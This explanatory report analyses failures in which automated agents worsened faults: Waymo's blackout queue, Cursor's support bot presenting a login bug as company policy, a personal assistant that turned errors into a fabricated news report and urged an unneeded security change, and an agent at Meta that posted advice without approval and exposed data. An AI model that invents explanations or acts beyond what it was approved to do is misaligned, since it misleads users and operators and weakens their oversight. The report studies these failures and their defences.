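The following example uses invented numbers. A company has 600 cars, and each needs help about once an hour, so about 10 requests arrive per minute. An employee takes one minute on average to answer a request, so about 10 employees are busy on average. The company has 20 on duty. If the cars run into trouble independently, standard queueing formulas imply that only about one request in 270 has to wait.

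Now a blackout covers the streets where half the cars are driving. Those 300 cars drive for an average of six minutes between requests instead of an hour. Answering them all promptly would keep about 48 employees busy, but there are only 20, so a queue forms. It stops growing when so many cars are stuck in it that the rest send only 20 requests per minute. If *T* is the average number of minutes from a request to the end of the answer, this happens when

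300 / (6 + T) + 300 / (60 + T) = 20

which gives a *T* of about 13. At any moment, about 205 of the 300 cars in the blackout are standing still. So are about 50 of the other 300, although their streets have power, because they share the same staff.

Unlike a retry storm, this queue limits itself because a waiting car does not send copies of its request. But the cars are waiting in traffic lanes, and they may indirectly create new requests by blocking other robotaxis.

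Twenty employees were plenty for independent requests because the peaks of some cars coincided with the lulls of others. Suppose there are *n* cars, each with a probability *p* of needing help at a given moment, and any two have a correlation of ρ. The number needing help at once has a mean of *np* and a standard deviation of

√( np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

With 600 cars, a *p* of 1/60 and no correlation, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3, so 20 employees leave a margin of more than three standard deviations. A correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard deviation to about 17, so the same margin is just over half a standard deviation. The mean is still 10, so a manager looking at average demand would see no difference.

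If cars request help independently, a growing company can also employ fewer remote staff per car and still answer promptly, because the standard deviation of demand grows only with the square root of the fleet size. But having fewer staff per car leaves the company more exposed when many cars need help at once. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told city officials that the company analyzes demand for remote help in great detail and can increase the supply. However, its records of past demand would include few examples of a blackout this large.

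The blackout also overloaded Waymo's other support lines. City dispatchers called the first-responder hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it probably on hold. Transport Topics reports that a passenger in a stuck car tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked. Waymo could not have moved employees from a quiet line to a busy one, because the blackout had made every line busy.

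### Identical agents

The requests were correlated partly because the cars were in the same blackout and partly because they ran the same software. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk called *monoculture collapse*, in which agents built on the same or similar models tend to share blind spots, so a single unusual input can make all of them fail together. In the paper's example, five fraud-detection agents derived from one model all miss the same new scheme, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe.

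Reid and colleagues write about language-model agents within one organization, and the parallel with robotaxis is imperfect. The fraud detectors they describe are all wrong, whereas a robotaxi that waits for confirmation at a dark intersection may be making a sensible choice, and on an ordinary day it gets an answer quickly. The harm came from hundreds of cars following the same rule at once and depending on the same small staff. This better fits the paper's more general point that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone.

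Human drivers also handle dark signals badly, but in different ways. Some hesitate, some push through, and some turn down a side street, and none needs permission from a shared office. A mix of robotaxi companies might provide some of the same variety. The blackout was a poor test of this because Tesla's cars in the city had human drivers on board, and Smart Cities Dive could not establish whether the outage had affected cars run by Zoox, a smaller operator.

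Identical software has an advantage too, since one update can correct every car. It can also give every car the same new mistake.

### What the cars added

Most of the figures come from Waymo or from city agencies, and each had reasons to count differently.

| Measure, December 20 | Figure | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals crossed | More than 7,000 | Waymo |
| Cars in the affected area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 | Waymo |
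| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars moved by first responders | 2 | Waymo |
| Incidents in which first responders moved cars | At least 4 | SFMTA |
| Separate incidents reported to the city | 42, against 6 the Saturday before | SFMTA |
| Longest call to the first-responder hotline | 53 minutes, mostly on hold | SFMTA |
| Incidents in which cars blocked public transit vehicles | 7, with one delay of 41 minutes | SFMTA |

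SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve manually. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders retrieved two. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The 829 robotaxis made more than 1,500 long stops, an average of about two each. SFCTA and KQED both mistakenly describe these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The CPUC's definition covers any stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance. The count therefore leaves out shorter stops, which can also block an intersection. Waymo says that not all the stops were at dark signals and that some were due to congestion or other drivers. It also says the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of the stops, but does not say after how long.

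Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, at least three quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long stop. That is a reasonable record for the cars' driving, but it is less reassuring about the evening, because the total includes the earlier hours, when the staff could keep up.

SFMTA concedes that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Calls to 911 were about 40 percent above average, and the large majority did not involve robotaxis. The blackout also closed subway stations and halted trains under the bay for a time. The sevenfold rise in reported incidents is some evidence that the cars had an effect, but it is a poor estimate of the size of that effect, because people stuck in a jam may be more likely to report a robotaxi, while transit workers were too busy to record everything they saw.

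A better analysis would compare the 1,593 stops with the number on a normal Saturday, and look at how long they lasted and where they happened. Waymo reports such data to the CPUC but claims it is confidential. The stops totaled at least 53 hours, but some of those cars would have been stopped in traffic anyway.

The cars probably caused a small share of the congestion across the city but a large share of the delay at particular intersections. The evidence is strongest for the emergency vehicles, because the city has the times and places where a car was in their way. SFMTA argues that preparing for the next emergency is more important than measuring the cars' exact effect. That is partly fair, but the measurement would help in choosing a remedy. If the dark signals caused most of a jam, quicker answers from remote staff would do little to clear it.

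### When the service should have stopped

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

The timeline mostly supports him. Cars returning to a depot also have to cross dark intersections, so a suspension works best while remote staff can still answer. Waymo waited nearly an hour after the surge began before suspending service, and reports of stuck cars peaked after the suspension. The company also had earlier warnings. It had been recalling cars since 3 p.m., and SFMTA describes an emergency in June 2025 when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

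Waymo gave its reasons for continuing service at a hearing before a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors on March 2, 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, said the company had wanted riders to reach their destinations. Waymo also found that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, especially with trains out of service. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new riders in the affected area while finishing the trips already under way.

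Other critics and defenders focused on the cars' dependence on people. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the *Chronicle* that the cars could have resolved the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on employees in the Philippines to assess an emergency in San Francisco. Jain answered that their location had made no difference. He is probably right, since a queue like this depends on how many people are answering and how quickly.

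Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for daily operations but not for a disaster. Waymo apologized for its poor communication with the city, but according to SFCTA, its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity. Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* that in January the company had also refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later.

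### Fewer questions

Waymo's main change reduces the number of requests cars send to remote assistance. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there take this into account at dark traffic signals. Jain said that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and says it has improved staffing for major incidents.

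In the hypothetical example, reducing how often cars request help would work better than hiring. If the cars in the blackout drove for 30 minutes between requests instead of six, the original 20 employees could answer most requests immediately. However, a car might proceed when it should have waited, which would be more serious than a delay. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance repeats online reports that some cars drove through dark intersections without stopping on December 20, but these reports are weak evidence.

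The new regional setting and the alert both deal only with dead traffic signals. After an earthquake, cars could encounter rubble, crowds or closed bridges and all send requests that neither measure covers. A broader safeguard would monitor the length of the request queue, whatever the requests were about, and take cars off the road before staff fell behind.

### What regulators have done since

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department can also limit a company's fleet size when safety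 requires it. Some provisions take effect later than others.

The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute call, although an employee who answers may still be unable to move the car. The emergency zones will probably prevent moving cars from approaching a fire, but they will do less about a car that has already stalled there. The DMV's announcement also mentions training and qualifications for remote staff, but no minimum number of staff for a surge.

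The CPUC has done less about emergencies. In May its staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved the company's expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had protested the expansion, citing the blackout. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest as outside the scope of the review and noted that the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads. SFMTA had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority, but the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, mostly covers administrative issues such as exemptions and permit reinstatement.

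A new state law, SB 1246, lets local authorities penalize a company whose car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 and says companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028. The threshold is high for an emergency. The penalty might have applied in the case of the ambulance on December 20, but it would not apply to a car that held up a fire engine for 20 minutes.

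## Agents that gave false explanations of technical faults

An agent can also make a fault worse by explaining it wrongly. People who receive a false explanation often have no way to tell that it is false. In the best-known public example, a customer-support bot presented a software bug as company policy.

### A login bug and an invented policy

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere, began to log some users out when they switched devices. A user who asked customer support about this received an email from "Sam", an AI bot, that attributed the logouts to a policy Anysphere did not have. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, adds that Sam called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

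The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Many users believed the policy was real. Some called it "asinine" and threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and some reportedly did. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy". He blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", apologized, and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

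Nobody has published the number of cancellations. *Incident 1039*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, says only that the incident "reportedly" led to cancellations. It is also unclear how many customers received the false explanation. eWeek describes an email to one user, while a *New York Times* article excerpted in the database entry says the bot gave the explanation to several customers.

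Sam only marginally counts as an AI agent, because its only reported action was answering email. Otherwise the case is a fairly clear example of a coupled failure. The bug would have logged people out even without Sam, Sam was responding to a question about the logouts, and its response upset people whom the bug alone would not have upset.

### What the invented policy added

A customer who hears that a bug is causing the logouts can wait for a fix, but one who needs two computers and hears that the cause is a permanent policy has a good reason to cancel at once. A one-device rule would also affect more people than the bug, because it would apply to everyone, including people who used Cursor on two devices and had never been logged out. Customers also usually resent a decision made at their expense more than a mistake.

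A false explanation can also hide the fault. If support says the logouts are expected, customers have no reason to send the details engineers need to find the bug. At Cursor, the false explanation didn't last long because the invented rule was so unpopular that customers complained in public, and a cofounder saw the complaints. A milder invented rule, such as one that logs everyone out once a day, might have gone uncorrected for months.

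The policy was believable mainly because a one-device limit would produce exactly what users were seeing, and other subscription services have such limits. The explanation also came from the company's support address, under a person's name. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticized the company for not telling users that Sam was a bot. A label would have given customers some reason to doubt the email, though many would probably have believed it anyway, since they would expect a company's support bot to state its rules correctly.

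It is unclear how many customers cancelled because of the policy. Some may have left because of the logouts, and others because they resented being fooled by a bot. But eWeek reports that frustration spread once users had accepted the policy as real, which suggests that the false explanation caused most of the cancellations.

A support bot can also do harm without inventing anything. Melanie Warrick, cofounder of a healthcare startup, told Goldman that Cursor kept showing her an error with advice to try again in a few minutes, but the error never cleared. Several times, support sent her the same canned reply, which she thought an AI had probably written. She stopped using the product.

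### Silent failures in one personal assistant

Cursor's customers discovered the invented policy by comparing their experiences. A personal assistant has only one user, so its false statements are harder to catch. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs such an assistant, and *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines the failures it did not report.

The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It uses OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, to exchange messages with Wu over WhatsApp and Discord, and about 40 scheduled jobs gather information and send digests. The study covers 22 incidents from April 9 to June 2. In each one, something went wrong in the live system while no automated indicator showed a problem, and the investigation produced a full postmortem. Wu wrote the postmortems with Anthropic's Claude, which also helped build the system and drafted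 the paper. The assistant itself runs on other models, mainly from the Qwen family.

Wu sorts the incidents into five classes according to how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool on the Mac stopped at an invalid character, which shut down a monitoring script for seven days |
| Mistaken design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
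| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | News of an exhausted free quota reached Wu as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Chained hallucination and fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a report about an industry crisis |
| Skipped steps and blind spots in diagnosis | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

The true cause of the quota error was lost without any model inventing an explanation. The fallback provider's reply gave the cause, but three programs in a row then shortened the message, each in a reasonable way, until the alert contained nothing anyone could act on. Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, but in an agent system the next reader of a vague error message may be a language model, which will try to interpret it.

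The longest failure went unnoticed for 60 days. Backups to an external disk were failing because macOS denied scheduled programs access to it. The same restriction blocked several of the investigators' diagnostic tools, which returned empty results. The investigators (Wu and Claude) took these to mean that nothing was wrong.

One incident was a coupled failure unrelated to the agent's explanations. After handling an alert, the agent saved a note that the task was complete, choosing a filename that happened to belong to a control file. Whenever that file contained text, the system instructed the model to reply with a short acknowledgment if nothing needed attention, and another program removed these acknowledgments from outgoing messages. Wu's messages got no reply for 13 hours.

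### How an error message became a news report

Wu coined *fail-plausible* for a failure in which a language model turns an internal error into a fluent, false account. The term builds on *gray failure*, an older name for cases where part of a cloud service degrades while its monitors show it as healthy. Neither kind of failure warns the operator, but a fail-plausible one also gives them a convincing story about something else.

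The main example began in a nightly job called "dream", which looks for patterns across about 290 notes. Several model calls each extract material from some of the notes, and a final call combines the results. A malformed character in text copied from the web crashed a program while it was writing a request to the model, so the request went out incomplete. The receiving program rejected it with HTTP 400, a standard code for a request that a server cannot process.

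The job's logging function sent its error messages to the same output that the next program read as data, so the messages ended up in the store meant for material from the notes. The final model call, which had instructions to find connections between different fields, received the error codes and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a popular site for sharing AI models. The assistant sent Wu the analysis as a routine digest.

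Wu says that every component behaved as designed. This is true of the model but slightly overstates how well the logging function worked. The model's task was to find a theme, and trouble at a technology platform is a natural theme for a collection of error codes. Nothing in the digest pointed to a malformed character, and it was believable because it arrived at the usual time, in the usual format, and described something that could easily have happened.

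Wu's postmortems split each cause into a trigger, an amplifier and a *concealer*, meaning whatever kept people from noticing. The malformed character was the trigger, and the misdirected error messages were the amplifier. The most important repair addressed the amplifier with a single instruction that sent error messages to a separate output, so they could no longer be mistaken for data.

### Three other fabrications

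In another incident, a monitoring program sent an alert, and the system saved it in the chat history as though the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, Wu asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The assistant replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told Wu to give the Mac's job scheduler access to the entire disk. Nobody had diagnosed a problem that called for this. The change would have weakened a security setting. If the original fault had persisted, Wu might also have thought the repair had failed and tried something more drastic.

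Weeks later, the investigation of the failed backups found that missing disk access for scheduled programs was in fact a problem on that machine. The model's advice had been roughly right, but Wu still counts it as a fabrication because the model had no information about the fault. That seems correct. An operator who judged the assistant by this result would trust its next guess too much.

The third fabrication came from a weekly review. When the model call failed, a fallback script sent leftover section headings as if they were the review. The status file said a model had written it, because the program always recorded that. The result looked plausible enough that casual reading didn't reveal the problem for weeks. Wu calls this a hallucination "implemented in shell", the Mac's command language. The incident fits the definition of fail-plausible poorly because no model turned an error into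 a story, even though Wu writes that the model behaved as trained in all four cases.

In the last of the four cases, an evening digest announced that Wu's project had been released to the community. The version number was real but appeared only in an internal changelog, and the model invented a source for the news. The system had given the model an accurate list of that day's relevant research papers as background, with no explanation of what the list was for, and the model inferred that the project had shipped. There was no technical fault in the usual sense, so this is the weakest example of a failure made worse, but it shows that removing error messages from a model's input is not enough to prevent fabrication.

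### Who noticed

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70 percent of the silent failures. Wu typically noticed that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's had not arrived. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 audit checks, and nearly all passed during most incidents. Wu eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and these readings kept finding more than the automated checks did.

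The share is approximate, and Wu suggests it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. A reader also has to know enough to object. Wu knew whether the project had shipped, but would have had to look elsewhere to learn that there was no crisis at Hugging Face.

Wu also tested the audit rules against the first 15 incidents. The rules that existed before each incident would have fully prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the original audit failed because no rule covered that kind of problem. By Wu's scoring, the rules added afterward would block a repeat, at least in large part, in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu concludes that audits are good at preventing old failures from returning but bad at predicting new ones.

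The zero is less striking than it looks because the study includes only incidents in which every automated indicator stayed green, which excludes any failure the audit caught in time. Wu makes this point about the automated tests but not about the audit. The 87 percent has a different weakness, since the people who wrote the new rules also judged whether those rules would work. To guard against this, Wu deliberately broke the system to see whether each new rule raised an alarm. One such test showed that 67 existing checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

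All of this evidence comes from one system with one operator. No independent reviewer classified the incidents, and failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing. Claude had a part in writing the postmortems, which matters more here than it would in most studies because the subject is language models that produce convincing explanations of faults. Wu has published all the postmortems and says that readers can trace every number to the public files. This is a good check on the counts but a weaker one on the explanations of what caused the failures. The figures therefore provide little evidence of how often other assistants fail this way. The chain behind the Hugging Face report is better evidence, because each step is a specific program behavior that an outsider could reproduce. A later section describes laboratory tests of undetected errors, which provide some of the comparison missing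 from this single case.

### Rumors about the November 2026 outages

Outsiders can also give false explanations. The Microsoft outage that silenced the hotel's pool alarm was one of several within about a week. Apple, JPMorgan Chase, United, Workday, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency also had outages, and many people online decided that someone had caused them all.

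There is no public evidence of a coordinated attack. Several companies blamed technical problems, including some that arose while they were patching security flaws. Walker (2026) says in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages are probably unconnected, though they may reveal related weaknesses. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Analysts dispel 'conspiracy theories' surrounding recent tech outages* that researchers at the consultancy Forrester called the real causes "considerably less exciting" than the theories.

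PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, analyzed posts about six of the outages. Sabin (2026) reports in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* that suspected bots wrote roughly 30 percent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. The share was 26 percent for Microsoft's outage and 31 percent for Bank of America's. Suspected bots wrote 28 percent of the posts that linked Chase's outage to others.

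These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the other posts bots wrote. Sabin gives that comparison only for Workday, which makes software for payroll and personnel departments. Suspected bots wrote 34 percent of the conspiratorial posts about its outage and 27 percent of the other posts, a small difference. If one in five posts about Workday was conspiratorial, then about 24 percent of the suspected bots' posts were conspiratorial, against 18 percent of everyone else's. Deleting every suspected bot would have left about two thirds of the conspiratorial posts in place. For Microsoft, the suspected bots' share of conspiratorial posts was slightly below their share of ordinary posts about Workday, so it is not clear that they favored conspiracy theories about Microsoft at all.

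Many bots post about any large event. In *Bots Led Online Discussions About Cellular Outage*, Cyabra estimated that fake profiles produced 18 percent of the content on X about a US cellular outage in February 2024. Those profiles mostly praised some phone companies and criticized their competitors, often using false claims. Cyabra, like PeakMetrics, sells tools for detecting fake accounts, so it has a reason to draw attention to them.

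Nothing shows that the accounts in the November analysis were AI agents. PeakMetrics describes its tool as identifying "likely automated or coordinated accounts", which could include a simple script or a group of people who post on instruction. The tool sorts accounts by how likely they seem to be automated, and PeakMetrics says it may mark unclear ones for further investigation. Some suspected bots posted identical messages about Microsoft's outage, which fits copying better than a language model writing each post. Sabin reports that nobody knows who ran the accounts. A PeakMetrics spokesperson said most of the activity was meant to game the platforms' algorithms, with some foreign influence that the company could not measure.

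The number of posts also does not show how many people read or believed them. Graphika, another company that studies online influence, says bots often join a story that real people have already started. It cites research on online communities concerned with vaccines, where the vast majority of people engaged with posts by humans and never with bots' posts criticizing vaccines. The figures therefore do not fully support the headline's claim that bots "amplified" the panic.

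The rumors were believable largely because the outages were real and close together. The week had more outages than any other in the past year, according to Downdetector, which collects users' reports of service problems, though longer records show comparable periods. A senator said it would be the greatest coincidence in history if they were unconnected. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, traces one rumor to a scheduled test of the national emergency alert system. An anonymous cryptocurrency account warned that banks and the internet would shut down on the day of the test, November 17, and told people to keep their cryptocurrency on an offline device. Videos in French and Russian then cited the Microsoft outage in support. Cursor's policy was also a false explanation that gained credibility from a fault people could see for themselves.

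### Defenses

At Cursor, the most useful safeguard would have been a rule that the support bot may state a policy only if it can link to the published text. The bot would have found no such text, so it would have had to say that it didn't know why the logouts were happening and pass the question to a person. That answer is less satisfying than the one it gave, but it would have reported the bug to someone who could investigate. If a second customer had described the same symptom, the bot could have mentioned that too. A list of known bugs would probably not have helped the first customers who wrote in, because engineers had not yet identified the problem.

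A link to a policy does not prove that the policy caused a fault. Even if Cursor had had a one-device policy, the bot could have quoted it accurately and still been wrong about why users were logged out. To attribute a fault to a policy, a bot needs evidence from the customer's account, such as a record that the system ended the session for that reason.

Wu's defenses mostly control what the model receives. Error messages go to a separate output, the system removes alerts from the chat history before the model sees it, and labels show where background material came from and how reliable it is. These would have addressed the three cases in which a model invented something. The weekly review needed an ordinary fix, a status file that records what actually happened. It would also help to let a job like "dream" produce nothing, because a model that must write a digest every night will write one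 even when its input is garbage.

As a last line of defense, Wu also tells the models not to invent facts and lists forbidden phrases taken from earlier fabrications. After these and other changes, patterns such as long causal chains and conclusions introduced by "therefore" fell by 53 to 92 percent in one job's output. A model can drop these patterns and still state something false in plainer language, so the figures measure a change in style better than a change in accuracy.

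A second model can check the output each day. Wu's checker found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs, one of which made it report that a text had been cut short when it had not. A checker is most useful if it has access to the original error logs. Otherwise it judges a fluent report by how it reads, as the human reader already does. A checker with the logs could have detected that the Hugging Face analysis was based on failed requests. Access to the logs matters even more when the reader is an engineer who may act on a false explanation, as in the cases at Meta and Amazon in the next section.

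None of this stops rumors, because the companies don't control the people or bots that spread them. The companies can, however, decide how long the public waits for an explanation. Sabin reports that speculative posts about Microsoft's outage nearly tripled on the second day, when nearly one post in five offered an alternative explanation. There is little reason to leave people guessing, but this is only weak evidence that silence caused the speculation, since a longer outage also gives more people a reason to post.

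A company should not guess at the cause either, because an early official explanation may be wrong and is harder to take back than a rumor. It can publish the symptoms it has confirmed, say it does not yet know the cause, and give a time for the next update. The notice has to be on a system that does not depend on the failing one. Google's status page depended on the failing system in June 2025. Support bots could then quote the notice when customers ask what is wrong.

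## Bad advice to engineers at Meta and Amazon

Cursor's support bot misled customers, who could cancel their subscriptions but could not change the company's systems. An engineer who believes a wrong answer can do more damage. In March 2026, news came out that engineers at Meta and Amazon had followed bad advice from AI tools, and that this had affected many other people.

### The forum answer at Meta

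A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, and some employees then had access for almost two hours to company and user data they were not authorized to see.

The Information broke the story from internal messages and an incident report. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Clayton compared the agent to OpenClaw, the framework behind Wei Wu's assistant, and said it had done nothing except answer a question. A footer identified the answer as a bot's, and the employee's own reply on the thread showed that they knew this. Clayton also said that the engineer who acted on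 the answer could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks, which more or less concedes that the advice was wrong.

The claim that the agent posted without approval comes from the internal documents, not from Meta's public statements. The Verge reports that only the engineer who used the agent was supposed to see the answer, but that it is unclear whether that engineer planned to post it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) qualifies nearly every detail with "reportedly" or "allegedly", but the incident itself no longer needs that caution because Meta has confirmed it.

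Meta has not published the question, the advice or the number of employees who gained access. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach. The article also cites a source who said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

Meta's main defense was that a person could have given the same bad advice. That is true, and a system that lets one engineer's mistake expose user data needs fixing whoever suggested the mistake. The Verge replied that a person might have tested the answer before sharing it. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, argued that the agent needed no special access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted it. A company that restricts what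 its agents can do, but not what people do on their advice, is still exposed to this kind of breach.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website and app had several outages in early March. During the worst, on March 5, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that more than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector that month, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

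The *Financial Times* then reported that Amazon's own documents connected a series of outages to AI. Amazon published a rebuttal saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The version on Amazon's website has "an AI tool" instead of "an agent". In both versions, the AI's only reported contribution was advice, but an agent might have searched the wiki as one step in a longer task, while an AI tool could be little more than a search box that summarizes pages.

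The press reports and Amazon's replies differ on four points.

| Point | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor in a "trend of incidents" over several months | One recent incident involved AI tools, and its cause was "unrelated to AI" |
| Code | AI coding features led to some of the outages | No incident involved AI-written code |
| Approval | Senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | There is no such requirement |
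| Meeting on March 10 | A mandatory "deep dive" into the outages | A routine weekly review |

Some of these claims are compatible. Amazon's denial covers incidents within about a week, while the internal document described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. An "AI-assisted change" could also be one an engineer made by hand after asking an AI tool for advice, which is what Amazon says happened.

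Roytburg writes that someone deleted the reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting, and that the *Financial Times* saw both versions. The deletion is suspicious, but someone may have deleted the reference because it was wrong. A note to staff by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, is better evidence that managers were worried. According to CNBC, he wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store. Amazon says the *Financial Times* has corrected some of its initial claims.

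Amazon's claim that the incident was "unrelated to AI" is hard to defend. Its reason is that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. That explains why the error did so much damage, but the engineer made it after following an AI tool's advice. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked the distinction. Amazon had made a similar argument about an earlier outage involving its coding agent Kiro, saying that misconfigured access can cause trouble with any developer tool.

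Amazon has not said which outage followed the bad advice, though Roytburg's headline connects the advice to the website's crash, and the six-hour outage is an obvious candidate.

### Neither case clearly passes the test

A coupled failure has to begin with a fault that the agent did not cause. At Meta, the only publicly recorded event before the agent's advice is an employee's question. If the employee was trying to repair something broken, the case may qualify, but if the question was about setting up something new, the agent's advice started the incident.

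It is also unclear why the Amazon engineer wanted advice. The wiki page was already outdated when the tool read it, but this was a flaw in documentation, and there is no sign that it had harmed anyone before. Counting it as the original fault would make the definition so broad that almost any wrong answer would qualify.

Harm followed the advice in both cases, although Meta's unspecified additional issues and the weak limits in Amazon's systems also contributed. On the available evidence, bad advice seems more likely to have started these incidents than to have made existing outages worse. They are still relevant because engineers ask the same tools the same kinds of questions during an outage, when a wrong answer adds to harm already under way.

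### From an old page to a confident answer

Internal documentation can stay out of date long after a system changes because updating it is rarely anyone's most urgent job. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a team of eight engineers who took weekly turns responding to incidents and kept their runbooks, or instructions for handling known problems, in an internal wiki. The company expected them to update the runbooks after an incident but did not enforce this, and active problems came first.

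A person who opens an old page often sees signs that it is out of date, such as the date of the last edit, a link to a tool that no longer exists, or the name of a team that has since dissolved. An AI tool that answers from the page can omit these signs. Its answer is in the present tense and sounds as sure as one based on a page from last week. Amazon's word "inferred" also suggests that the wiki may never have contained the advice, in which case the tool added its own mistake.

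The answer then reaches someone with permission to act on it. That person may be short of time, and the answer looks finished.

Only part of this sequence is on record. Amazon has confirmed the outdated source, but nobody has published the source of the advice at Meta. Neither company has said whether its engineer was in a hurry or whether the answer showed a date. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice.

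Showing the source and its date beside the answer would help, but *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of people who monitor companies for cyberattacks, gives reasons to expect only a limited benefit. One participant warned that the sources a model cites are not always reliable. Another had seen models give plausible reasoning for wrong answers, which suggests that an explanation can increase trust in a mistake. The date would be more dependable if ordinary software, rather than the model, copied it from the wiki. Software could also compare that date with the latest change to the service and warn the engineer if the page is older.

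### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or do something harmful because the system recommended it. The second kind of error might apply at Meta and Amazon.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) measured how people's reliance on advice changes with experience. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, and they could change their own answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on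 the group. The fifth conversation showed how much the assistant's record affected its influence.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted well to the assistant's record. An assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, they could not distinguish the two, and the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them more often (48 percent of the time) than the one that had always been right (38 percent).

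An engineer gets feedback too, but often only after the change is live. This is good enough for a routine command, because a wrong answer fails at once and does little damage. But with a rare change to permissions or to a critical service, the engineer may not learn of a mistake until it causes an incident. If the tool has answered a hundred routine questions correctly, the engineer has good reason to trust it, and may also trust it on a question it is much worse at answering.

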